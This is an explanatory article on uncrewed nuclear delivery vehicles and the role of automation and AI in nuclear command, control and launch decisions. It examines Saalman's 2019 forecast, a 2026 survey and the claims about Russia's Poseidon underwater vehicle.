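# Uncrewed nuclear delivery platforms and AI in nuclear launch decisions

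## Nuclear delivery, autonomy and who decides to launch

A nuclear warhead reaches its target aboard a delivery platform, which may be a missile, a bomber, a submarine or an uncrewed vehicle. An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, vessel or spacecraft with nobody aboard, steered remotely by operators or by its own computers. Older texts use the word "unmanned", and the usual abbreviations are UAV for an uncrewed aerial vehicle and UUV for an uncrewed underwater vehicle. Military analysts have claimed that uncrewed aircraft, underwater vehicles and space planes could become carriers of nuclear weapons enabled by artificial intelligence (AI), and that the speed of AI could push humans out of the decision to launch. Both claims involve a computer taking over a person's role, but in the first it steers a warhead towards a target chosen by a president, while in the second it helps decide whether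 to strike at all.

The second job belongs to nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3: the people, sensors, links and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and order a launch. The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, cites an estimate that it contains 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, and a budget estimate of $154 billion to sustain and modernize them from 2025 through 2034. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes smaller, more centralized arrangements in India and Pakistan, with command hubs close to the political centre, and a simpler Chinese system with little Cold War hardware to replace.

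### Deterrence and launch on warning

A state deters a nuclear attack by maintaining a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after such an attack. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union sought this capability by spreading their warheads across bombers, submarines and intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in hardened silos, so that no single attack could destroy them all.

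Strategic stability exists when nuclear-armed states are confident that adversaries cannot undermine their deterrent. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) divides it into two parts: no side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and no side has an incentive to build up its arsenal. Because stability depends on confidence, a technology that does not yet work can still damage it. A government may put its forces on higher alert now if it believes that a rival's investment in AI will one day expose its submarines or missiles.

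Launch on warning means launching a retaliatory strike when sensors report an attack, before the incoming warheads land. The option matters most for missiles in silos, whose positions an attacker knows. In *Arms Control Today* in 2024, Frank von Hippel wrote that the main danger of such a posture is accidental launch and its main advantage is low cost. Costlow replied that the advantage lies in deterrence, and that the ability to launch under attack is one option among many for a president. An option to launch early may deter an attacker and still leave a president at risk of acting on a false report.

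The posture also explains how automation came into nuclear forces. According to Boulanin and colleagues, both superpowers began to see a use for it in the 1960s, and they automated threat detection so that radar data would reach leaders sooner and leave them more time to think.

### From warning to detonation

A retaliatory American strike would begin with sensors. Satellites look for the heat of rocket exhaust, and ground radars track the missiles. Software searches the incoming data for signs of a launch and automatically generates an alert when a signal crosses a preset threshold, such as a large enough heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. According to Saltini and colleagues, the American system does so only after two independent sensor systems detect the threat. The military calls this requirement "dual phenomenology". The two systems must work on different physical principles, as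 infrared satellites and radars do, because a fault or sunlight effect that causes a false reading in a heat sensor is unlikely to cause one in a radar at the same moment.

In the next stage, computers calculate each missile's trajectory, likely point of impact and time to arrival, and compare the tracks with intelligence databases to assess whether the alert is genuine. Officers in the command centres check the results and have the authority to reject them, but almost everything they see at this stage is computer output.

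The decision to launch is political, and in the United States the president alone makes it. Military commanders and advisers would join an emergency conference, and software would help to lay out the options and their consequences. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimates that the president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose. An aide stays nearby with a briefcase containing a book of attack plans. Gronlund (2018) describes these plans as ranging from strikes on a few military targets to an all-out attack on Russia. To give the order, the president calls the Pentagon's war room and reads out a code from a card to prove their identity.

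From here on the system favours speed. The defence secretary may help to confirm that the order came from the president, but the Congressional Research Service (2021) notes that an officer in the war room can do this instead. It judges that doubts about whether the order is lawful would more probably lead to consultation and changes than to a refusal. Software composes the emergency action message, the encrypted signal that carries a launch order, only after a person has decided to launch. It can do so very quickly because the formats exist in advance. Several channels carry the message, in case an attack has destroyed some of them. Very-low-frequency transmitters reach submarines through seawater, but only in one direction, so a submerged crew can receive an order but not reply. Relay aircraft can rebroadcast the message if the ground stations are gone.

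Crews then launch the weapons. At a missile field, officers still do this by turning keys, under a rule that two people must act together. Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the American missile force, describes the missile complex as self-contained in most situations, with no connection to outside computers.

Once an ICBM has left its silo, nobody steers it. During the boost phase, the guidance system measures the missile's acceleration, works out its position and corrects its course. The warheads then coast through space and re-enter the atmosphere above their targets. They become armed only in flight, to guard against a detonation in the silo, and a fuze sets them off. Machines therefore act alone in raising the alarm and calculating what it means, and again in everything from ignition to detonation, while people control the steps in between.

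### A missile is already uncrewed

The last stage already happens without a crew in some nuclear weapons, although people often assume that this is what makes nuclear drones new. Ballistic missiles have never had crews, and Boulanin and colleagues point out that they already operate autonomously after launch. Cruise missiles are even closer to drones, since they are in effect small uncrewed aeroplanes that fly one way, following their own instruments or the terrain below, possibly for hours.

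The country that launches a nuclear missile also cannot stop it in flight. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, observed that a safety officer could blow up a missile on a test flight, but no American missile with a nuclear warhead carried the equipment for it. He found this odd, because a 1971 US–Soviet agreement obliges each side to make every effort to disable or destroy a weapon it launches by accident. He searched military and contractors' archives and found no official study of how to do so.

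The reason was fear of the enemy rather than any technical obstacle. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear command, in which the Air Force's bomber and missile command refused a self-destruct device because the Soviets might learn to trigger it. Frankel thought cryptography could address most of this worry. Each missile would have a random 32-bit number and respond only to a matching signal. With about four billion possible numbers and a receiver that accepts no more than 100 attempts, an enemy's chance of guessing correctly is about one in 43 million. The risk of a spy stealing the codes was harder to rule out, and Frankel conceded that no general principle could reduce it to zero. A commander whose whole purpose is certain retaliation may worry more about a small chance that the enemy could disable the force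 in flight than about the chance of a mistaken launch.

The order to launch a nuclear missile is generally final. However, Frankel's account is old, and Boulanin and colleagues mention in passing that some one-way weapons may permit an abort after launch, without naming any.

### What a vehicle on patrol would add

An uncrewed vehicle that behaves more like a bomber or a submarine than a missile could be new. Boulanin and colleagues attribute its value more to its physical properties, starting with endurance, than to its degree of autonomy. Without a crew that needs food and rest, an aircraft can stay up for days and an underwater vehicle can stay out for months. They cite a solar-powered Airbus aircraft that flew for 26 days in 2018, but it was an ultralight that could not have lifted a warhead, so its flight doesn't show that a nuclear-armed aircraft could stay up that long. Still, a weapon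 that keeps moving is harder to find and destroy, which would strengthen a second-strike capability.

A recoverable platform is a vehicle that its owner can send out armed and bring back, unlike a missile or torpedo. Sending one on patrol in a crisis would not amount to an attack, and leaders would have more time to decide and perhaps to recall it. Operators could also change its route or target on the way. Crewed bombers and missile submarines already offer most of this and, unlike uncrewed platforms, carry officers who can question a garbled message, notice that something is wrong and decline to act.

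The absence of a crew matters most when the vehicle loses contact with its commanders. Bombers and submarines often keep radio silence, since an enemy could intercept or jam their signals, and their crews carry on under standing instructions. An uncrewed vehicle has only its software. Remote control does not work in deep water, so Poseidon, a large nuclear-powered underwater vehicle that Russia has been developing, would have to run by itself. The promised benefits of recall and stealth therefore conflict, because a vehicle can be recalled only while it can receive signals, and reception is often worst where the vehicle is hardest to find.

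A recoverable vehicle can also operate autonomously before anyone orders an attack. On armed patrol, it may navigate, avoid pursuers and run its own systems for weeks, and the attack order may never come. A missile flies autonomously only after that order, because ordering its launch means ordering the attack. For a recoverable vehicle, "launch order" therefore has to mean the order to use the warhead, not the order to leave base.

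### Automation, machine learning and human control

Engineers do not agree on where automation ends and autonomy begins. Boulanin and colleagues describe a usage in which an automatic system, such as a robotic arm in a factory, follows a fixed procedure and cannot handle unexpected events. The US Defense Science Board, an advisory body to the Pentagon, reserves "automated" for systems that follow strict rules and "autonomous" for those that compose and choose among different courses of action to reach a goal. Others, such as the historian of technology David Mindell, see only a difference of degree. An ordinary ballistic missile is automated under the board's definition but autonomous under a broader one, which defines autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task, such as navigation or target selection, without human input during the task. The broader definition is more convenient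 for nuclear weapons because it does not depend on the kind of software inside.

Reliability depends heavily on the kind of software. In rule-based software, programmers write the instructions by hand, such as raising an alert if the heat signal exceeds a set value, and anyone who knows the rules can predict the output. In machine learning, the program finds statistical relationships in large numbers of examples and applies them to new cases. This works much better for recognizing images or sorting noisy signals, but even the designers may be unable to explain a particular result. Boulanin and colleagues cite research from the mid-2010s in which changes too small for the eye to see made an image-recognition program mislabel pictures, and other work in which programs "recognized" objects in meaningless patterns with over 99 per cent confidence. Image recognition has improved greatly since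 then, but the shortage of examples is harder to fix in the nuclear case. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports a common concern that history offers too few nuclear crises to train such systems well.

Taking people out of a launch decision would not necessarily require advanced AI. Boulanin and colleagues argue that fairly traditional rule-based programs would be enough to automate command and control further, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliation, in the 1980s. Governments have held back mostly because they are reluctant to trust such systems.

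Analysts describe a human as being in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a specified action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, it acts without direct oversight. The arrangement can differ for each action, so a single strike can involve all three. The software that composes a launch message has a human in the loop because it waits for the president's decision. The software that raises an alert has a human on the loop because officers can dismiss the alert but do not approve it beforehand. Once the missile is in flight, the human is out of the loop. A government's promise to keep a human in the loop therefore means little unless it names the action, and Su and colleagues find that states have yet to agree on what such terms mean or which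 actions they cover.

Here, a machine "decides" something when its output determines what happens next and no person has to approve it. The two questions for any nuclear weapon or command system are what the machine decides before a human gives the launch order and what it decides afterward.

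## The forecast that uncrewed vehicles would carry nuclear weapons

In the executive summary of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Saalman (2019) wrote that uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs), uncrewed aerial vehicles (UAVs) and space planes, which are reusable spacecraft that land on a runway, were "likely to be the AI-enabled platforms of choice for future nuclear delivery". Saalman, a specialist in Chinese nuclear and advanced conventional weapons, edited the collection of essays on AI and nuclear risk in East Asia. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent body that studies armaments and disarmament, published it in October 2019. The essays grew out of a 2018 workshop in Beijing, and the 13 contributors came from East Asia, Russia and the United States.

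Four of the contributors presented the volume in Seoul on 24 February 2020, at an event SIPRI held with the Swedish embassy. Asia Times, a news site, exaggerated the forecast in its report. It opened with "Terminator-style nuclear weapons", changed "platforms of choice" to "weapons of choice" and added that robots might replace strategic bombers and missile-armed submarines. Saalman wrote in her summary only that AI-enabled systems could supplement or even replace older military systems, and did not name bombers or submarines. She put the reasoning more cautiously at the event. According to Asia Times, she said that a threat to the survival of nuclear forces pushes states towards platforms that are "more survivable, but less controlled".

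### From fear of a first strike to a vehicle without a crew

The summary gives the reasoning in only a few sentences, but the chapters fill in much of it. It starts with a government that fears a disarming first strike, one that would destroy so much of its arsenal that it could not retaliate. Li Xiang, one of the Chinese contributors to Saalman's volume, worries that AI could help American reconnaissance identify the launch sites, routes and deployment rules of China's mobile missiles. China's deterrent depends on an attacker being unsure of these things.

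Saalman, who reviewed 904 Chinese-language technical and strategic texts, reports that American analysts worry most about false positives, in which a warning system signals an attack that is not happening, while Chinese analysts worry more about false negatives, in which the system misses a real one. A government that fears missing an attack has good reason to want weapons that would survive one it did not detect. Saalman's introduction also describes "strategic time pressure", the argument that faster warfare forces leaders to delegate more command to machines, but this bears more on who orders a launch than on what carries the warhead.

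Longer endurance reduces the number of vehicles a state needs to keep some on patrol at all times. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) notes that crews of the B-2, an American stealth bomber, have flown missions of up to 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80. With refuelling, an uncrewed aircraft could stay up for several days, until it ran short of engine lubricant or something broke. The paper also cites a record of 64 days for a refuelled aircraft, set in 1958 by a Cessna 172 with people aboard. A crew may therefore limit endurance less than the comparison with the B-2 implies, at least in a light aircraft that is not under attack.

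Autonomy comes last, because software has to do the crew's work whenever remote operators lose their connection. AI therefore matters less to the forecast than the forecast's wording suggests, and Saalman herself calls AI only an enabler or enhancement of systems that often already exist.

This argument has gaps. An enemy has more time to find an aircraft that stays up for a week, and Horowitz and colleagues expect cheap drones to be less likely to survive than expensive ones, so the cheap ones would be less useful to the poorer states that might find them most attractive. A state that fears a first strike can also build more missiles, move them more often, put more of them on crewed submarines or adopt launch on warning. The argument explains why such a state might want an uncrewed nuclear carrier, but not why it would choose one over these alternatives, which it already knows how to operate.

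### Collisions and unknown payloads

Right after the forecast, Saalman raises doubts about it, one of which concerns collisions. In her chapter on China, she suggests that the country could use swarms, large groups of cheap vehicles that coordinate their movements, to follow and perhaps intercept American ships and aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. The seas around China are already crowded and tense. If an underwater drone struck a missile submarine there, the submarine's government would have to judge whether a software fault or an order had caused the collision, and the drone would have no captain to question. Saalman thinks the line between accidental and deliberate collisions is unclear, and that the risk of escalation is hard to gauge when at least one of the vehicles is nuclear. An unarmed drone could cause the same crisis, so this danger does not depend on the forecast.

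Saalman is also unsure what the vehicles would carry. Many modern weapons are dual-capable, meaning they can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and a radar operator cannot tell which. Her examples include the DF-ZF, a Chinese hypersonic glide vehicle whose payload China has left open, and the CJ-10, an air-launched cruise missile that may exist in both versions. This ambiguity could make an attacker more cautious, but it could also lead a country under conventional attack to believe the attack is nuclear. For some UAVs and UUVs in the region, governments have not even made clear whether they intend them for combat.

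Jiang Tianjiao, another contributor, argues that some autonomous platforms, including UUVs, increase the risk of accidental launch and nuclear war because accidents happen and people lack control over the vehicles. He also fears that terrorists could obtain the technology from a drone that crashed or was shot down. His short chapter does not explain how an accident at sea would lead to a launch.

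### Who would accept the risk

The forecast does not explain why any government would trust an uncrewed vehicle with a nuclear weapon. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green take up that question in a paper published two months after the SIPRI volume. They start from what the political scientist Scott Sagan called the "always-never dilemma". A nuclear force must always be able to launch when its leaders order it to and must never launch otherwise, but no organization can fully guarantee both.

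More automation may help ensure that nuclear weapons can always be used when ordered, but make it harder to ensure that they are never used by accident or without authorization. A state confident of its second-strike capability gains little from a stronger guarantee of retaliation, so the added risk of an accident is not worth it. A state that doubts whether it could retaliate at all gains much more and may accept the risk. Horowitz and colleagues expect such a state to be readier to deploy long-endurance autonomous platforms and to automate its early warning, targeting and launch procedures. They add that a regime that fears a coup might also automate its nuclear forces so that it has to trust fewer people.

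Their examples fit the argument. In 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of the American bomber and missile command, said he liked having a man in the loop on the planned B-21 bomber, particularly for nuclear missions. But in 2012 a Russian air force general said Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. Two officers' remarks are weak evidence for a general rule, though, and an air force led by pilots may want pilots for other reasons.

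The paper is more persuasive about what could go wrong. Designers can encrypt the radio link and program a vehicle to fly home if it loses contact, but these measures can fail. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran, and the Iranian government obtained its technology. In 2007 a software fault caused eight piloted F-22 fighters to lose navigation, fuel systems and some of their communications as they crossed the international date line.

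Hacking is also a problem, because nobody is aboard an uncrewed vehicle to disable a compromised system by hand. Cutting the radio link would block one route of attack, but the owner could then no longer recall the vehicle, and an attacker could still plant malicious code through the software that ground crews use for maintenance. The worst case that Horowitz and colleagues consider, which they think is less likely, is that a third party takes over one state's nuclear-armed vehicle and uses it to attack another state.

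Horowitz and colleagues also write that leaders who send such a vehicle on patrol have effectively delegated the decision to start a nuclear war to its communications links and onboard software. That is an overstatement if the warhead stays locked until a human sends a code. People would then still decide whether to use the weapon, and the vehicle would have custody of it, which means keeping it safe, in the right place and out of other people's hands. If it failed to do so, the result could be a lost warhead and a diplomatic crisis, both of which they mention, without any nuclear explosion. Their description would be accurate for a vehicle whose software could release the warhead without a new order.

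The concern applies mainly to recoverable platforms, although Horowitz and colleagues note that some one-way weapons might be able to loiter after launch while waiting for permission to strike. Launching such a weapon would not necessarily mean an attack had begun.

### What a survey found in 2026

More than six years after the forecast, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) examined how far the three countries had brought AI into their nuclear forces. Saalman meant the survey as a basis for talks on confidence-building measures, not as a test of her earlier prediction, but it is a useful check because she looked for places where AI, uncrewed vehicles and nuclear forces overlap.

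Saalman used official documents and technical, media and industry reports to identify the nuclear and nuclear-related systems with the strongest potential for AI integration. She grouped them by what the AI might do, such as guiding a missile, analysing images or steering a vehicle. A system can therefore appear in the survey without firm evidence that it contains any AI. Saalman acknowledges that information about the exact nature of the AI is not always available, and she sometimes reasons by analogy. For example, she thinks the B-2 bomber probably uses AI in the same ways as the older B-52 because the two need similar capabilities, and that India's Mirage 2000 aircraft may contain AI because France has added it to its own.

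The main vehicles that she lists under autonomy are these:

| Vehicle | Country | What it is | Connection with nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| BZK-005 | China | Long-range reconnaissance aircraft | Could watch an adversary's nuclear forces |
| GJ-11 | China | Combat aircraft | Could disrupt or attack nuclear forces, depending on payload and mission |
| Jiutian | China | High-altitude aircraft that releases small drones or missiles | Same as the GJ-11 |
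| Extra-large UUVs | China | Underwater vehicles in development | Could gather intelligence, lay mines and hunt submarines |
| Ghatak | India | Stealthy jet combat aircraft in development | No defined nuclear mission, but could contribute to escalation |
| Various UUVs | India | Underwater vehicles for surveillance, and potentially as decoys or for strikes | Could monitor nuclear vessels |
| XQ-58A Valkyrie | United States | Experimental combat aircraft | Has flown in formation with the nuclear-capable F-15E |
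| X-62 VISTA | United States | Modified F-16 that AI can fly, with people aboard | Tests software that other aircraft could use |

Saalman does not report that any of them has a nuclear warhead or an assigned nuclear mission. Her Chinese group also includes the CJ-10, which may be able to carry a nuclear warhead, but it is a cruise missile. The American X-62 is not uncrewed in the ordinary sense, since the Secretary of the Air Force rode in it in May 2024 while AI flew it close to another fighter.

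"Nuclear-related" is a much wider category than "nuclear-armed". The 2019 volume defined a nuclear weapon system to include command, early-warning and reconnaissance systems as well as warheads and delivery vehicles. A drone can therefore be nuclear-related because it watches or protects a missile base, hunts a submarine or accompanies a bomber. Sometimes the link is weaker still. Saalman counts the X-62 partly because engineers once used it to test a forerunner of the steerable engine thrust in the F-22, a fighter that she calls technically nuclear-capable.

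In her conclusions, Saalman describes China's uncrewed aircraft and underwater vehicles as conventional systems that could obstruct or even destroy nuclear forces. She cites in support a June 2025 analysis of Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian nuclear bombers. Such attacks could strengthen the fear of a first strike that the forecast starts from, but a government could still respond with something other than nuclear-armed drones.

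China's record supports the same conclusion. The Chinese systems that Saalman links most closely with nuclear delivery are missiles, glide vehicles and bombers. In August 2021 China tested a glide vehicle on a system that travels through low orbit before descending towards its target. The open sources that Saalman collected show China relying on means other than nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicles, although it would be an obvious candidate to adopt them if insecurity alone led states to do so. She leaves the possibility open for the United States, writing that the tests alongside nuclear platforms could serve future nuclear missions.

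### What would confirm or refute it

Saalman's forecast had no date, so time alone cannot prove it wrong. Saalman counted hypersonic glide vehicles as uncrewed vehicles when she contrasted China's ambiguity about such vehicles with Russia's clearer nuclear aims. A glide vehicle is launched on a rocket, separates and manoeuvres to its target at great speed, so it is much more like a missile's warhead than a craft on patrol. If glide vehicles and missiles count, the forecast was already true when she made it, so it needs a narrower definition of an uncrewed vehicle.

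A modest version of the forecast would come true if one state deployed a nuclear warhead on an uncrewed aircraft, underwater vehicle or space plane. Good evidence would be the state officially assigning the vehicle a nuclear mission, testing it with its warhead design, or stationing units that store and guard warheads at its base. Longer flights and better autopilots would show only that the vehicle had become more capable. For uncrewed vehicles to become "platforms of choice", several states would have to give them a large share of their warheads, or choose them over new crewed bombers and submarines.

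That stronger version would look mistaken if the nuclear powers kept replacing their bombers and submarines with crewed ones, which serve for decades. The choices of states that fear a first strike would be the best evidence, because the argument is about them. A lack of reports of nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicles would be weaker evidence, particularly for China, which has long been vague about what its uncrewed vehicles are for.

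The modest version of the forecast is most likely to be true of Russia, which Saalman's 2026 survey does not cover. The clearest example of an uncrewed nuclear carrier in the 2019 volume is Russia's Poseidon. Vasily Kashin reported in his chapter on Russia that it was already undergoing sea trials.

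## Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered underwater vehicle

Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo about 20 metres long, with a nuclear warhead in its nose. A submarine would release it to cross an ocean by itself and attack a coastal target. Soviet scientists pursued a similar idea in the 1950s. According to Slovenske novice's *V Belem morju izplula »podmornica sodnega dne«, nosi lahko več jedrskih konic*, they gave up because they could not fit a reactor into such a small hull, and without one the weapon could travel only 30 kilometres.

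The modern version became public in November 2015, when Russian television filmed a page of a briefing book at a meeting between President Vladimir Putin and defence industry officials. The page showed an "autonomous underwater vehicle" called Status-6, according to TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025). Volny.cz's *Nosič jaderného Armageddonu* reports that American intelligence considered the leak deliberate. The programme was already several years old. Construction of the Khabarovsk, a submarine designed to carry the weapon, began in July 2014, according to Nilsen's *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (2026). Putin announced the programme in March 2018.

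Russian announcements of progress since then are hard to reconcile. *Russia completes testing of 'Poseidon' thermonuclear torpedo* (Natalucci) reports that Putin declared the underwater tests successful and complete in February 2019. In January 2023 the state news agency TASS reported that reactor trials were over and that a factory had made the first batch of weapons. Yet on 29 October 2025 Putin said that a test the day before was the first in which the reactor had started after a launch from a submarine. The earlier tests had therefore not included nuclear propulsion after a submarine launch, the feature that distinguishes Poseidon from a very large ordinary torpedo.

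Putin did not say where the 2025 test took place, how far the vehicle went or how long the reactor ran. Nobody outside Russia has verified the test. TWZ found few of the signs it would have expected, such as movements of Russian support ships or NATO intelligence vessels. However, one ship-tracking analyst reported six unidentified ships on the day of the reported test off Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago where Russia tests weapons.

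Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) did not believe that Poseidon was operational as of March 2026. Their *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* gives 2027 as the scheduled date of delivery to the navy. Putin has been more optimistic. Portal Obronny's *2M39 Posejdon* quotes him as saying in May 2026 that the work was in its final stage, and in July that the vehicle would soon enter combat duty. It also notes that the date has slipped several times.

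The submarines are easier to check than the weapon. The Belgorod, a converted cruise-missile submarine, joined the navy in July 2022 and can reportedly carry six Poseidons. The Khabarovsk, which can reportedly carry another six, was due to enter service in 2020 but left its building hall only in November 2025. Russian military blogs reported that it put to sea for trials on 17 August 2026, but neither the shipyard nor state media confirmed this. A third boat, the Orenburg, is under construction. Kristensen and colleagues expect the first two to share a home port in Kamchatka, on the Pacific, where Russia is upgrading the warhead storage area. Norman Polmar, a naval analyst cited by Honrada in *Новая российская подводная лодка с ядерными торпедами будет искать бреши*, thinks Russia intends to build 30 Poseidons for four submarines. There is no public proof that either the Belgorod or the Khabarovsk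 has a finished weapon aboard.

### Where the performance figures come from

Many outside estimates of Poseidon's performance probably began as Russian claims. The page filmed in 2015 listed a range of 10,000 kilometres and a depth of 1,000 metres. A Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail attributes the same range to analysts and a two-megaton warhead to arms control experts. But Hwang and Kim, in a chapter of Saalman's 2019 volume, trace the two-megaton figure to an unnamed source whom TASS quoted in May 2018. Kristensen and colleagues warn of this problem in assessments of foreign arsenals, where reports cite one another until a guess looks like an established fact.

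Sources disagree most about Poseidon's speed. ClickOrlando's *Putin says Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone was tested successfully* (2025) cites Russian media for a speed of up to 200 km/h, while TASS has reported 60 to 70 knots, or roughly 110 to 130 km/h.

| Property | Russian claim | Outside estimate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 110 to 200 km/h | About 185 km/h (Cyprus Mail), possibly an exaggeration (TWZ) | No public measurement |
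| Depth | 1,000 m or more | Same figure | No public measurement |
| Range | 10,000 km on the 2015 page, sometimes "unlimited" | 10,000 km | Reactor run of unknown length, claimed by Putin |
| Yield | 2 megatons (TASS source), up to 100 in some reports | About 2 megatons | No known test of the warhead |
| Cobalt in the warhead | Press reports | Possible | No public evidence |
| Radioactive wave | Up to 500 m high, in accounts citing Russian experts | Disputed (Volny.cz) | Never tried |

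The power needed to push a body through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so travelling at 185 km/h takes about six times as much power as travelling at 100 km/h. It also makes much more noise. According to Slovenske novice, NATO's sonars could quickly detect Poseidon if it were too loud at high speed. It may therefore have to travel more slowly to avoid detection. At either speed, a depth of 1,000 metres would help protect it, because few weapons can reach that deep.

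Poseidon's reported weight also seems inconsistent with its reported size. A cylinder 20 metres long and 1.8 metres across displaces about 52 tonnes of seawater, but Russian media give Poseidon's weight as 100 tonnes. If both the size and the weight are right, Poseidon is about twice as dense as seawater and would sink to the seabed whenever it stopped, so it could not hover silently off a coast. One of the figures may be wrong, however.

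The reported cobalt warhead is physically possible. Ordinary cobalt around a warhead would absorb neutrons from the explosion and become cobalt-60, which is intensely radioactive and loses half its radioactivity about every five years. The 2015 page did describe making coastal areas unusable for a long time, but a large warhead exploding in shallow water would heavily contaminate a port even without cobalt, because it would throw radioactive water and mud into the air.

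The giant wave is much less plausible. An earthquake causes a tsunami by moving a long stretch of seabed, and the resulting waves are so long that they lose little energy crossing an ocean. An explosion makes shorter, steeper waves that spread out in a circle, shrink with distance and tend to break on the shallow shelf before they reach land. By common estimates, the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami carried about as much energy as five megatons of TNT. A two-megaton warhead would release less than half that energy, and only a small part of it would go into waves. The warhead could still wreck a harbour if it exploded nearby.

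### Radio in seawater

Seawater conducts electricity, so a radio wave drives currents in it and loses energy to them. Engineers measure the loss by the skin depth, the distance over which the wave's strength falls to about 37 per cent. In ordinary seawater, the skin depth in metres is roughly 250 divided by the square root of the frequency in hertz. A signal at 100 megahertz, in the FM radio band, has a skin depth of about 2.5 centimetres. At 20 kilohertz, in the very-low-frequency band that navies use to reach submarines, the skin depth is about 1.8 metres, so a receiver has to be within perhaps 10 or 20 metres of the surface.

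Extremely low frequency signals penetrate deeper into seawater. The United States once ran a transmitter at 76 hertz, and Russia has one on the Kola Peninsula at 82 hertz, a frequency with a skin depth of about 28 metres in seawater. A submarine can receive such a signal at a depth of a hundred metres or more. But the antennas are tens of kilometres long, and the signal carries very little information. The American system needed about 15 minutes to send a three-letter code, and it was used mainly to tell a submarine to come up and listen for a longer message on another channel.

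At 1,000 metres even these signals are useless, because an 82-hertz wave would have passed through about 36 skin depths and kept less than a thousand-trillionth of its original strength. Sound travels much better than radio in deep water, but takes about an hour and a half to cover 8,000 kilometres, and a fast vehicle would have trouble detecting a faint signal over its own noise. Furgolle (2026), in *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain*, lists communications among the main limits on underwater drones in general.

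The message itself could be short, with one code for "stop" and another to select a different target from a list already on board, but receiving it would be harder. Poseidon would have to rise and probably slow down, giving up the depth and speed that are supposed to protect it. It could do so at set times, but its designers would have to decide what it does if it receives no signal. If it aborts, an enemy can stop it by destroying or jamming the transmitter, which is unacceptable for a weapon of retaliation. If it continues, it will do so even when an abort signal has been sent but fails to arrive. Russia has not said publicly whether Poseidon can receive any signal after launch. Recall and retargeting are both doubtful because the big fixed transmitters would be among the enemy's first targets in the war for which Russia supposedly wants Poseidon.

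### Eighty hours to the target

Poseidon would take 80 hours, or more than three days, to travel 8,000 kilometres at 100 km/h. An intercontinental missile covers a similar distance in about 30 minutes. Even at the highest speed that Russian media have claimed, Poseidon would take 40 hours. If it travelled at 20 km/h to stay quiet, it would take almost 17 days.

Poseidon does not support the argument that machines must take over launch decisions because people are too slow. A defender who detected one in mid-ocean would have hours or days to track it, consult allies and call Moscow. If the defender failed to detect it, there would be no warning, and a faster computer in the command centre would not help. The launching side has no need to hurry either, since a submarine already at sea can wait for orders.

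The time pressure could be greater if the carrier submarine released the weapon close to a coast. Gazzetta.gr's *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα* reports that William Alberque, a former NATO and American arms control official, suggests Poseidon's targets might include American, British or French bases for nuclear submarines. A government that discovered a Poseidon near such a base might want to move its submarines out quickly, but the missiles on submarines already on patrol would remain available for retaliation.

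Poseidon could travel for days after launch, and nobody could recall it during that time. A ballistic missile cannot be recalled either, but its flight is too short for diplomats to arrange much. With Poseidon, two governments could agree on a ceasefire on the second day of the voyage and still see a port destroyed on the fourth. The government that launched it could warn the other side and reveal the route, if it was willing and its own navy knew where the vehicle was.

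Alberque also suggests that Poseidon could stay at sea for a long time as a second-strike weapon. Its computers would then have custody of a warhead before anyone had ordered its use. It would need either a radio link to receive the order to attack, which deep water blocks, or a rule for attacking without an order. There is no public evidence that Russia has chosen either arrangement. If Poseidon instead stays in its tube until the order comes, the submarine's crew (about 100 people on the Khabarovsk, according to Volny.cz) keeps custody until launch.

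### Guidance and the claim of AI

Almost nothing about Poseidon's guidance is public. Satellite navigation does not work underwater, so the vehicle probably uses inertial navigation, which calculates its position from its own measured movements, as a ballistic missile's guidance does. Small errors add up. A good naval system may drift by about a nautical mile a day, which would put Poseidon about six kilometres off after 80 hours. That is tolerable for a two-megaton warhead aimed at a city, but it could put the vehicle on the wrong side of a headland. Poseidon could correct the error by comparing sonar readings with a stored map of the seabed, but the sonar would make noise.

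None of this requires AI. The American submarine Nautilus used inertial navigation to cross the Arctic under the ice in 1958. Poseidon would certainly be autonomous under the broad definition, but so is an ordinary missile in flight. Furgolle sets a higher standard for the underwater drones that navies want, which should be able to perceive their surroundings, adapt their behaviour and react to unexpected events during a long mission. He considers the technology for fully autonomous military use to be at a very early stage. He leaves torpedoes out of his study because drones are usually reusable.

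Arie Koichi, another contributor to Saalman's volume, applies the label more freely, offering Poseidon as an example of how "AI-based nuclear weapons" could evade countermeasures. His evidence is that the Russian defence ministry considers Poseidon invulnerable, but we can't infer anything about its software from that. TASS has said that the vehicle manoeuvres actively, which could equally mean that it follows a preprogrammed zigzag or that it responds to a pursuer.

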